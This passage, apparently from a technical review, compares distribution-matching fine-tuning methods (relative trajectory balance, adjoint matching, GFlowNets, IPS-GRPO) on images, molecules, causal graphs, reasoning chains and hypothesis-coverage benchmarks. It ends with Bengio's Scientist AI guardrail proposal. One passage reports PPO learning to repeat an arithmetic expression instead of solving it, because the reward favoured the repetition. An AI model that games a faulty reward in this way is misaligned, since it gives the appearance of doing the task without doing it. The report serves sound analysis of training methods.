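*Amortizing intractable inference in diffusion models for vision, language, and control* (Venkatraman, Jain and Scimeca, 2024) aims at the same target with relative trajectory balance. This method applies the trajectory balance loss with a reference model to denoising trajectories. If the loss is zero for every trajectory, the fine-tuned model gives each one its original probability multiplied by exp(r(x)/β)/Z, where x is the final image. Adding up the probabilities of all trajectories that end in x gives the target probability of x, without a separate backward policy.

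The paper that introduced relative trajectory balance reported that reinforcement learning with a KL penalty missed modes in a simple test, where the original distribution was an even mixture of 25 bell curves and the target weighted them unequally. Deleu, Nouri and colleagues (2025), in *Relative Trajectory Balance is equivalent to Trust-PCL*, traced the failure to a reward that defined a different target. With the right reward and the same kind of off-policy samples, a basic policy gradient recovered the distribution as accurately as relative trajectory balance. They also proved that the relative trajectory balance loss equals, up to a constant factor, the loss of Trust-PCL, a 2018 reinforcement learning method.

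In diffusion models, a KL penalty may also miss the target distribution because of the starting noise. Fine-tuning leaves the distribution of starting noise unchanged, and the penalty compares the fine-tuned model with the original separately for each starting point. Suppose half the starting points always lead to an image with reward 1 and half to an image with reward 0. If the later steps are deterministic, any change to them makes the KL divergence infinite, so the split stays at 50:50 instead of reaching the target of 73:27 for β = 1.

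*Adjoint Matching* (Domingo-Enrich, Drozdzal and colleagues, 2024) proves that this bias disappears if fine-tuning adds enough noise during generation to make the final image independent of the starting noise. The paper calls this a memoryless schedule. DDPM, the standard noisy sampler for diffusion models, already satisfies the condition. Relative trajectory balance also generally needs a memoryless schedule, because without one its loss cannot reach zero when the distribution of starting noise is fixed. *Improved techniques for fine-tuning flow models via adjoint matching* (2026) extends adjoint matching to other schedules and notes that the memoryless one is sufficient to reach the target.

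Adjoint matching computes the reward's gradient at the final image, carries it back through the original model, and trains the change at each step to match it. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues trained on one reward model, ImageReward, and evaluated on another. Before training, the model had a diversity of 56.5 and a preference score of 17.9. DRaFT-1 ended with a diversity of 27.4 and a preference score of 24.4, and adjoint matching ended with 37.2 and 24.5. Adjoint matching kept considerably more diversity at almost the same preference score, but still lost about a third of the original model's diversity. Reducing the reward's weight by a factor of 12.5 raised diversity to 43.1 and lowered the preference score to 23.3.

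### Good molecules per test

In drug discovery, a useful measure of success is how many distinct, promising molecules a model finds before the testing budget runs out. REINVENT, a widely used method, trains a small language model that writes molecules as text. It maximises a reward while keeping the model close to its pretrained version, so the molecules stay chemically valid.

GX-Chen et al. and Sinha et al. both tried to improve REINVENT on the SYNTH and ALL-AMIDE tasks. The reward combines simulated binding to a protein, a drug-likeness score, a limit on hydrogen-bond donors, and a check of whether software can find a way to synthesise the molecule. ALL-AMIDE also restricts the synthesis essentially to amide couplings, which are common and reliable reactions.

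MARA adjusts REINVENT's rewards so that good molecules have equal probability in the target distribution. IPS-GRPO replaces REINVENT's learning algorithm with GRPO and divides each reward by the outcome's frequency. In the table, yield is the number of distinct molecules above the reward threshold. The last two columns give the number of tests needed to find the first 100 of these molecules.

| Method | Task | Threshold | Yield, REINVENT | Yield, new method | Tests, REINVENT | Tests, new method |
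|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MARA | SYNTH | 0.80 | 6,569 | 6,834 | 1,042 | 1,015 |
| MARA | SYNTH | 0.85 | 1,614 | 1,796 | 4,114 | 3,654 |
| MARA | ALL-AMIDE | 0.80 | 5,433 | 5,635 | 1,427 | 1,407 |
| MARA | ALL-AMIDE | 0.85 | 1,098 | 1,235 | 4,360 | 3,943 |
| IPS-GRPO | SYNTH | 0.80 | 5,695 | 7,371 | 605 | 554 |
| IPS-GRPO | SYNTH | 0.85 | 418 | 1,580 | 2,934 | 1,178 |
| IPS-GRPO | ALL-AMIDE | 0.80 | 1 | 1,478 | over 5,000 | 773 |
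| IPS-GRPO | ALL-AMIDE | 0.85 | 0 | 20 | over 5,000 | over 5,000 |

MARA's gains in yield are about 4% at the lower threshold and 11–12% at the higher one, where they are within two standard errors. The gains also depend on sigma, which controls the weight of the reward relative to the pretrained model. The table uses a sigma of 128. Plain REINVENT had the higher yield in three of the four comparisons at 256, and MARA had the higher yield in all four at 512.

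MARA's extra molecules do not seem to include more kinds of molecule. For each method, GX-Chen and colleagues counted the molecules that all differed from one another by at least a set structural distance. On SYNTH at 0.80, the count was 67 for REINVENT and 59 for MARA, even though MARA found 265 more molecules. At 0.85, the count was 7 for REINVENT and only about 6 for MARA, out of the 1,796 molecules MARA found. The counts on ALL-AMIDE were also nearly equal. These results would be expected, because MARA's target favours families with many good variants.

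### Why the two baselines disagree

IPS-GRPO's gains look much larger, but the baselines differ too much between the two papers for a direct comparison. On ALL-AMIDE at 0.80, REINVENT found 5,433 molecules in one paper and 1 in the other.

A smaller budget cannot explain this. GX-Chen and colleagues allowed 10,000 tests on both tasks. Sinha and colleagues report a budget of 5,000 tests for ALL-AMIDE alongside their results, but 10,000 in their appendix. Either should have been enough, since REINVENT needed only about 1,427 tests to find its first 100 molecules in GX-Chen and colleagues' experiments.

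The stated reward formulas also differ. GX-Chen and colleagues multiply the four parts of the reward, while Sinha and colleagues take the fourth root of the product. A threshold of 0.80 on the fourth root requires a product of only 0.41, which should have made the task easier for the weaker baseline. The appendices also name different proteins for the docking simulation, an enzyme called ClpP in one and the main protease of SARS-CoV-2 in the other. That could change the difficulty of both tasks, but REINVENT's yields on SYNTH at 0.80 were fairly similar in the two papers. The published settings do not explain why REINVENT failed on ALL-AMIDE.

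The SYNTH results are better evidence for IPS-GRPO, because REINVENT worked there and the budget was 10,000 tests. Yield rose by 29% at 0.80 and almost fourfold at 0.85. However, IPS-GRPO found 1,580 molecules at 0.85, slightly fewer than the 1,614 that plain REINVENT found in the other paper, which used a different reward.

It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from inverse probability scaling. If each molecule counts as its own outcome, the scaling has an effect only when molecules repeat within a batch of 64. Sinha and colleagues did not compare IPS-GRPO with plain GRPO on these tasks, so the switch from REINVENT's algorithm to GRPO may explain much of the improvement. They also report no measure of structural variety, so the additional molecules may be new kinds or close relatives of those REINVENT found.

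## What coverage adds when the goal is to infer hidden structure

Molecule designers want many outputs, but a question such as whether a drug lowers blood pressure needs only one answer. That answer may depend on a latent variable, which is something nobody has observed, such as which of several mechanisms is at work in the body. When the observations fit several explanations, the best answer comes from weighting each explanation in proportion to how well the evidence supports it.

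### From reward to posterior

Write h for a possible explanation and D for the data. The prior, p(h), is the explanation's probability before anyone sees the data. The likelihood, p(D | h), is the probability of the data if the explanation is true. Bayes' rule combines them into the posterior, the explanation's probability given the data:

p(h | D) = p(h) p(D | h) / Σ p(h′) p(D | h′)

Computing the posterior probability of an explanation h given data D requires summing p(h) p(D | h) over every possible explanation, which is usually impossible. This sum is the partition function Z for the reward R(h) = p(h) p(D | h), so a sampler that draws each explanation with probability R(h)/Z draws from the posterior. Trajectory balance can train such a sampler without computing the sum. A policy that maximised the same reward would always return the most probable explanation.

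Suppose the data leave three causal graphs with posterior probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and only the first says that changing X changes Y. A model that has collapsed onto the first graph predicts the effect with certainty. Averaging over the posterior gives

0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.5

If the posterior is right, the effect exists in half of all such cases. The collapsed model's forecasts then have an average squared error of 0.5, compared with 0.25 for a forecast of 50%. The collapsed model is also a poor guide to what to test next. Its forecast implies that an experiment that changes X would provide no information, while under the posterior the result would provide one bit, the most that any yes-or-no experiment can provide.

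Concentration does better if the task is to name one graph. Always naming the most probable graph is right 50% of the time, while naming a random draw from the posterior is right 38% of the time (0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2²).

A good forecast requires sampling all three graphs in the right proportions. A sampler that splits its probability evenly among them has perfect recovery but puts the chance of an effect at 0.33. Raising the reward to the fourth power, as in the early molecule experiments, puts it at 0.87.

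Reward maximisation with a KL penalty also targets this posterior if the reference model is the prior, the reward is log p(D | h) and β is 1, as the Bayesian reading by Korbak and colleagues implies. At β = 0.04, however, the target contains the 25th power of the likelihood, as if every observation had occurred 25 times. If the three graphs had equal priors, the first would then get more than 99.999% of the probability.

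### Learning causal graphs

Deleu, Góis and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian Structure Learning with Generative Flow Networks*, applied this idea to Bayesian networks, which represent the dependencies among variables as a graph of arrows without cycles. Most algorithms return one graph, which can lead to badly calibrated predictions when data are scarce. Sampling from the posterior usually relies on a Markov chain that changes one arrow at a time and can take a long time to move between groups of good graphs.

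Their sampler, DAG-GFlowNet, starts with a graph that has no arrows. At each step, it either adds an arrow that doesn't create a cycle or stops. *Generative Flow Networks* (2025), a thesis on the method, calls the problem an ideal fit because a graph is a collection of arrows. The arrows in a five-arrow graph can be added in 120 different orders, so the method needs a backward policy, as it does for molecules. Updating the reward takes little computation because a new arrow into Y changes only the part of the score that concerns Y. The likelihood in this reward averages over the numerical strengths of the arrows. *Joint Bayesian Inference of Graphical Structure and Parameters* (2023) extends the method to sample those strengths together with the graph.

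Five variables allow 29,281 possible graphs, few enough to compute the exact posterior. Deleu and colleagues computed it for 20 simulated networks with 100 observations each. The sampler's probabilities for single arrows, and for directed paths from one variable to another, correlated strongly with the exact ones. Answering the question about X and Y requires the path probabilities, because changing X can affect Y only along a directed path.

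Ten variables already allow about 4 × 10¹⁸ graphs, too many to enumerate, so larger tests measure how well a method recovers the true graph. On simulated networks of 20 variables, DAG-GFlowNet was competitive with the best alternatives by this measure.

The results on real data were much weaker. The test used 853 measurements of 11 proteins in immune cells and compared the sampled graphs with a 17-arrow reference graph that biologists had proposed. One measure was the chance that a method gives an arrow in the reference graph a higher probability than one outside it, which is 0.5 for random guessing. DAG-GFlowNet scored 0.541, and the six other methods scored between 0.479 and 0.548. Its graphs also needed an average of 22.9 changes to match the reference graph, whereas an empty graph would need only 17. The paper acknowledges that the reference graph may be wrong or incomplete.

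Inferring the graph is difficult partly because observation alone cannot distinguish some graphs. If X and Y are correlated, "X causes Y" and "Y causes X" may fit equally well. DAG-GFlowNet correctly sampled several graphs from such equivalent sets. Adding experiments that disturbed particular proteins raised its score to 0.700, compared with 0.665 for a Markov chain and 0.816 for an exact calculation of the arrow probabilities, so the data contained more information than either sampler extracted. Deleu and colleagues warn that the method can have problems as the dataset grows. One likely reason is that more data make the posterior more sharply peaked, so the sampler has to fit much larger differences in reward.

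### Reasoning chains as latent variables

A language model's reasoning can be treated in the same way. Let X be a question, Y its answer and Z a chain of reasoning between them. The probability of the answer is a sum over all possible chains:

p(Y | X) = Σ p(Z | X) p(Y | X, Z)

Given a question X and its correct answer Y, the posterior over reasoning chains Z is proportional to p(Z | X) p(Y | X, Z). A language model can easily compute this product for a given chain, but sampling chains from the posterior is hard because the model generates text from left to right and the answer comes after the chain.

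In the 2023 paper that included the random-integer experiment, Hu and colleagues trained GFlowNets to sample such chains. The reward was the language model's probability of the chain and answer. The models are small and old by current standards, with at most six billion parameters.

For a new question, the fine-tuned model samples several chains, and the original model samples an answer from each. Averaging over the chains approximates p(Y | X), although the experiments used a majority vote. Suppose there are two possible labels, and each of ten chains leads to the right one 60% of the time. If their errors are independent and ties are broken at random, the vote is right about 73% of the time. If all ten chains are identical and lead to the same label, the vote is no more accurate than a single chain.

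Posterior samples can also improve the original model, through a procedure called expectation-maximisation. The gradient of the answer's log-probability is

∇log p(Y | X) = Σ p(Z | X, Y) ∇log p(Z, Y | X)

Expectation-maximisation averages over the posterior. The expectation step draws chains from the posterior, and the maximisation step fine-tunes the model on those chains and their answers. If the sampler has collapsed onto one chain, the model learns only that chain.

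Filtering a model's own attempts, as STaR does, also gives exact posterior samples in the first round, provided the model draws each chain and answer at its ordinary probabilities. But a model that succeeds 1% of the time needs about 100 attempts for each sample. A trained sampler does most of its computation during training and may generalise to new questions.

In the first test, the model had to write the missing fourth sentence of a five-sentence story. GPT-4 rated the coherence of the completed stories at 3.4 out of 5 after GFlowNet training, 2.7 after supervised fine-tuning and 2.4 with prompting alone. The original human-written stories scored 4.3. These ratings show that the sampler took the ending into account, but a model that always wrote the same good sentence for a given story would have scored just as well.

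In the second test, a model classified sentences about films as objective or subjective. The chain was a phrase of at most five tokens, such as "about a factual event". The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Training | 10 labels | 20 labels | 50 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 64.3 | 69.1 | 89.7 |
| GFlowNet | 71.4 | 81.1 | 87.7 |
| GFlowNet, then supervised | 75.2 | 78.7 | 89.9 |
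| GFlowNet, no initial chains | 64.7 | 68.7 | 77.0 |
| GFlowNet, no initial chains or vote | 63.9 | 65.9 | 75.4 |

The GFlowNet did better than supervised fine-tuning with 10 or 20 labels and slightly worse with 50. The third row adds one maximisation step, which helped with 10 and 50 labels but not with 20.

The third test was arithmetic with a calculator that could handle only two numbers at a time, so the model had to break each problem into steps. Training used 1,000 problems with three or four numbers, plus 50 worked demonstrations. The table gives accuracy in percent.

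| Training | 3 numbers | 4 numbers | 5 numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 72.1 | 19.6 | 12.8 |
| PPO | 30.6 | 13.7 | 5.6 |
| GFlowNet, 50 demonstrations | 95.2 | 75.4 | 40.7 |
| GFlowNet, 10 demonstrations | 58.6 | 52.3 | 20.2 |
| GFlowNet, no demonstrations | 22.6 | 5.8 | 3.4 |

### Whether coverage explains the gains

Hu and colleagues attribute these improvements largely to sampling the whole posterior instead of a few of its modes, but their ablations suggest another explanation. Before training, they filled the GFlowNet's replay buffer with good chains, which in the arithmetic task came from the 50 demonstrations. Without these chains, the GFlowNet did worse than PPO on problems of every length. The team suggests that good chains are too hard for the GFlowNet to find when it isn't given any to start with.

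The classification task shows the same pattern. Its initial chains came from prompting the model to explain known labels. Without them, scores fell by 6.7 to 12.4 points, and the GFlowNet lost its advantage over supervised fine-tuning. In those runs, voting over ten chains, the step that depends most directly on diversity, added only 0.8 to 2.8 points.

Many of the sampled explanations also differed little in meaning. For objective sentences, the two most common were "about a factual event" and "describing a factual event". For subjective ones, "about a movie review" and "about the movie experience" made up 52% of the samples. In the arithmetic test, the model drew its ten chains at a temperature of 0.1, which makes them nearly identical, so averaging over different chains can't explain much of the model's accuracy.

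PPO failed at arithmetic partly because the reward was faulty. For the problem 8 + 7 + 2 + 7, it learned to repeat the expression without using the calculator. The language model assigned this repetition a log-reward of −2.39, compared with −11.72 for the correct steps. Hu and colleagues argue that the GFlowNet was less affected by this fault because it matched the whole distribution. But a sampler that sampled in proportion to this reward would produce the repetition about 11,000 times as often as the correct steps. By the end of training the reward was also squared, which raises the ratio to more than 100 million to one.

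The GFlowNet's high accuracy therefore shows that it did not reach its target on such problems. The demonstrations in its buffer probably kept it close to sensible chains. A better test of coverage would start PPO from a model already fine-tuned on the demonstrations and give both methods a reward that checks the final answer.

### Counting the admissible hypotheses

To measure coverage of explanations directly, one needs a complete list of them. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *HypoSpace*, built three kinds of puzzle for which a program can produce that list:

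- **Causal graphs.** The model sees which variables respond when an experimenter disturbs another, and proposes graphs that fit.
- **3D structures.** It sees a grid of blocks from above and proposes stacks that would look the same, with no floating blocks. Three occupied cells and a maximum height of three allow 27 structures.
- **Boolean expressions.** It sees how some combinations of two parental traits affect offspring, and proposes logical rules that fit.

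The benchmark reports validity (the share of proposals that fit the observations), uniqueness (the share that do not repeat an earlier one) and recovery. In most tests, the number of proposals equals the number of admissible hypotheses.

Chen and colleagues explain low recovery with a bound. If K hypotheses together have a share α of the probability, then N independent draws contain at most K + N(1 − α) different hypotheses on average. With 160 hypotheses and 99% of the probability on five of them, 160 draws yield an average of at most 6.6 different hypotheses, or about 4%, even if every proposal is valid.

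The strongest models tested, all from 2025, did far better than this: GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok-4 recovered at least 99% of the hypotheses on graphs of up to six variables. Independent sampling cannot explain such scores, because even a perfectly uniform sampler would recover only about 63% of the hypotheses with as many draws as there are hypotheses. The paper calls the draws independent, but it also describes feeding earlier proposals back to the model. The scores therefore measure how well a model extends a list without repeating itself, and the 63% bound does not apply to them directly.

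When the list grew to 160 admissible graphs, recovery fell to 71.2% for GPT-5, 72.4% for Gemini and 57.7% for Grok-4. Every proposal was still valid, and the shortfall came entirely from models repeating graphs they had already proposed.

On the hardest Boolean puzzles, GPT-5 recovered 48.0% of the admissible expressions and Gemini 47.4%, and many of their proposals were invalid. No model found any admissible expression with four or five operators, although GPT-5 found 68% of the simpler ones. Changing the temperature made little difference, and allowing three times as many proposals lowered Gemini's recovery to 37.3%. Asking for expressions of each complexity in turn improved recovery for four of seven models but reduced it for GPT-5 and Gemini. This method also used the true number of hypotheses at each level to divide up the proposals, and a scientist would not know that number.

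A preference for simple expressions can be appropriate, because many Bayesian priors favour simple explanations and a sampler with such a prior should rarely propose complex ones. Recovery gives all admissible hypotheses equal weight, so it measures something different from the accuracy of posterior sampling. It is the right measure when someone needs the full list of hypotheses, for example to make sure an experiment does not overlook a possible mechanism.

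Chen and colleagues also used measurements from yeast cells with one or two genes disabled. They report the same collapse there, but GPT-5 and Grok-4 found every admissible hypothesis, and Gemini and DeepSeek-R1 found 85.7%. The three weaker models found none because all their proposals were invalid. The recovery scores are multiples of one seventh, which suggests that there were only seven admissible hypotheses, too few to test coverage well.

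Sinha and colleagues used these puzzles in 2026 to compare training methods. They fine-tuned Gemma 3, a four-billion-parameter model, with a reward of 1 for any admissible hypothesis and 0 otherwise. All methods used the same KL penalty and number of samples. The table shows recovery on new puzzles, in percent, averaged over five runs.

| Training | Causal graphs | 3D structures | Boolean expressions |
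|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 16.0 | 31.6 | 9.5 |
| FlowRL | 12.8 | 26.9 | 10.7 |
| IPS-GRPO | 43.9 | 90.0 | 60.7 |

IPS-GRPO recovered roughly three to six times as many hypotheses as GRPO. This is strong evidence that changing the reward can improve coverage on small problems. FlowRL did worse than GRPO on two of the three tasks.

Low recovery can come from invalid proposals as well as repeats. But when Sinha and colleagues drew more samples, GRPO and FlowRL soon produced few new hypotheses. If invalid proposals were the main problem, the models would have kept finding new hypotheses, only more slowly. The comparison omits the model before fine-tuning, so it does not show whether GRPO lost coverage or failed to gain it.

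GRPO also collapsed only partially. There are 129 ways to occupy one to three cells of the 3 × 3 grid used for the 3D task. If the test puzzles are typical of these, a model that always proposed one valid structure per puzzle would recover about 8% of the valid structures, well below GRPO's 31.6%.

In these puzzles, equal rewards give the right posterior if all hypotheses have the same prior, because each hypothesis fits the observations either exactly or not at all. With noisy data or unequal priors, as in the example with three graphs, the reward would have to include the prior and the likelihood.

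### Scientist AI

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) apply this idea to AI safety in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. They argue that developers should build systems that explain the world instead of pursuing goals in it. In their proposed "Scientist AI", a world model would generate causal theories in proportion to their posterior probability, and an inference machine would answer questions by averaging over the theories' predictions. A theory's prior probability would halve with every extra bit needed to state it, so if two theories fit the data equally well, one that is ten bits longer would be about 1,000 times less likely.

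The safety argument depends on coverage. If two theories explain the data equally well and only one predicts that an action is harmful, a system that keeps only the other will approve the action. Bengio and colleagues compare keeping one theory to maximising a reward, and keeping both to matching it. They suggest averaging the probability of harm across theories and blocking an AI agent's action when the result is above a set limit.

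Suppose one theory has a posterior probability of 95% and predicts no harm, while another has 5% and predicts a 50% chance of harm. The averaged risk is 2.5%, which exceeds a limit of 1%, so the guardrail should block the action. But ten random draws would miss the second theory 60% of the time, and a 95% chance of including it requires 59 draws. A theory with a probability of 0.1%, which may matter if the harm is catastrophic, would require about 3,000 draws for the same chance. The proposed inference machine would learn the averages in advance, so it wouldn't need to draw these samples for each question, but it would still need training data that reflect the unlikely theories.

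In their 2025 proposal, Bengio and colleagues suggest GFlowNets as one way to train both parts. They argue that more computing power would bring the system closer to the correct probabilities, because the training objective has a unique optimum. This holds only if training reaches theories that the model rarely samples, since a GFlowNet trained on its own samples can have zero loss even after it has collapsed. They acknowledge that researchers have tried these methods only on short theories in narrow domains, with networks much smaller than frontier models.

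A follow-up paper, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, July 2026), describes a Predictor that estimates the posterior probability of statements in ordinary language. A second component, the Explainer, proposes hidden statements that might bear on a question, such as a proof sketch for a mathematical conjecture, and the Predictor can average over them.

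The design separates claims from facts. The sentence "smoking is harmless" in an old advertisement would enter the data as a record that the advertiser said so. The Explainer must then include the claim being true among the possible explanations for the statement, along with others such as the advertiser's motives. This rule guarantees that the system considers that one explanation, but not that the Explainer finds all the important ones.

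The paper's main theorem concerns a different danger, that training might produce a Predictor whose errors combine to cause harm. The upper bound on the probability of this is the largest share of dangerous Predictors at any level of training loss, multiplied by how much training could increase that share. The argument that both quantities are small relies partly on never rewarding the Predictor for the consequences of its answers. The step that separates claims from facts has a list of requirements but no finished algorithm. *AI Safety* (September 2026) treats Scientist AI as one part of a larger system that also needs independent verification and operational controls.

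### What no posterior can reveal

A posterior depends on its prior and likelihood. Hu and colleagues note that their method improves inference but does not add to the language model's knowledge. In the arithmetic task, the model gave high rewards to chains with a miscopied digit or a missing number, so better coverage of its posterior would have included more of those mistakes. Bengio and colleagues similarly acknowledge that the Predictor's target can be wrong if the data are insufficient, the prior is bad or the true explanation lies outside the model. Their theorem does not establish whether the posterior would identify the relevant dangers.

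More data do not always help. Suppose X and Y are correlated only because an unmeasured third variable affects both. A method that considers only graphs of X and Y has three options: X causes Y, Y causes X, or the two are unrelated. Enough observations will rule out the last option, but with equal priors, the other two can each keep a probability of one half however much data there are. Averaging over the graphs then gives a 50% chance that changing X will change Y, when the true chance is zero.

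Experiments that change X and Y separately could show that neither affects the other. All three graphs would then conflict with the evidence, but their posterior probabilities would still sum to 1. A sampler could match those probabilities exactly without ever proposing the missing variable.
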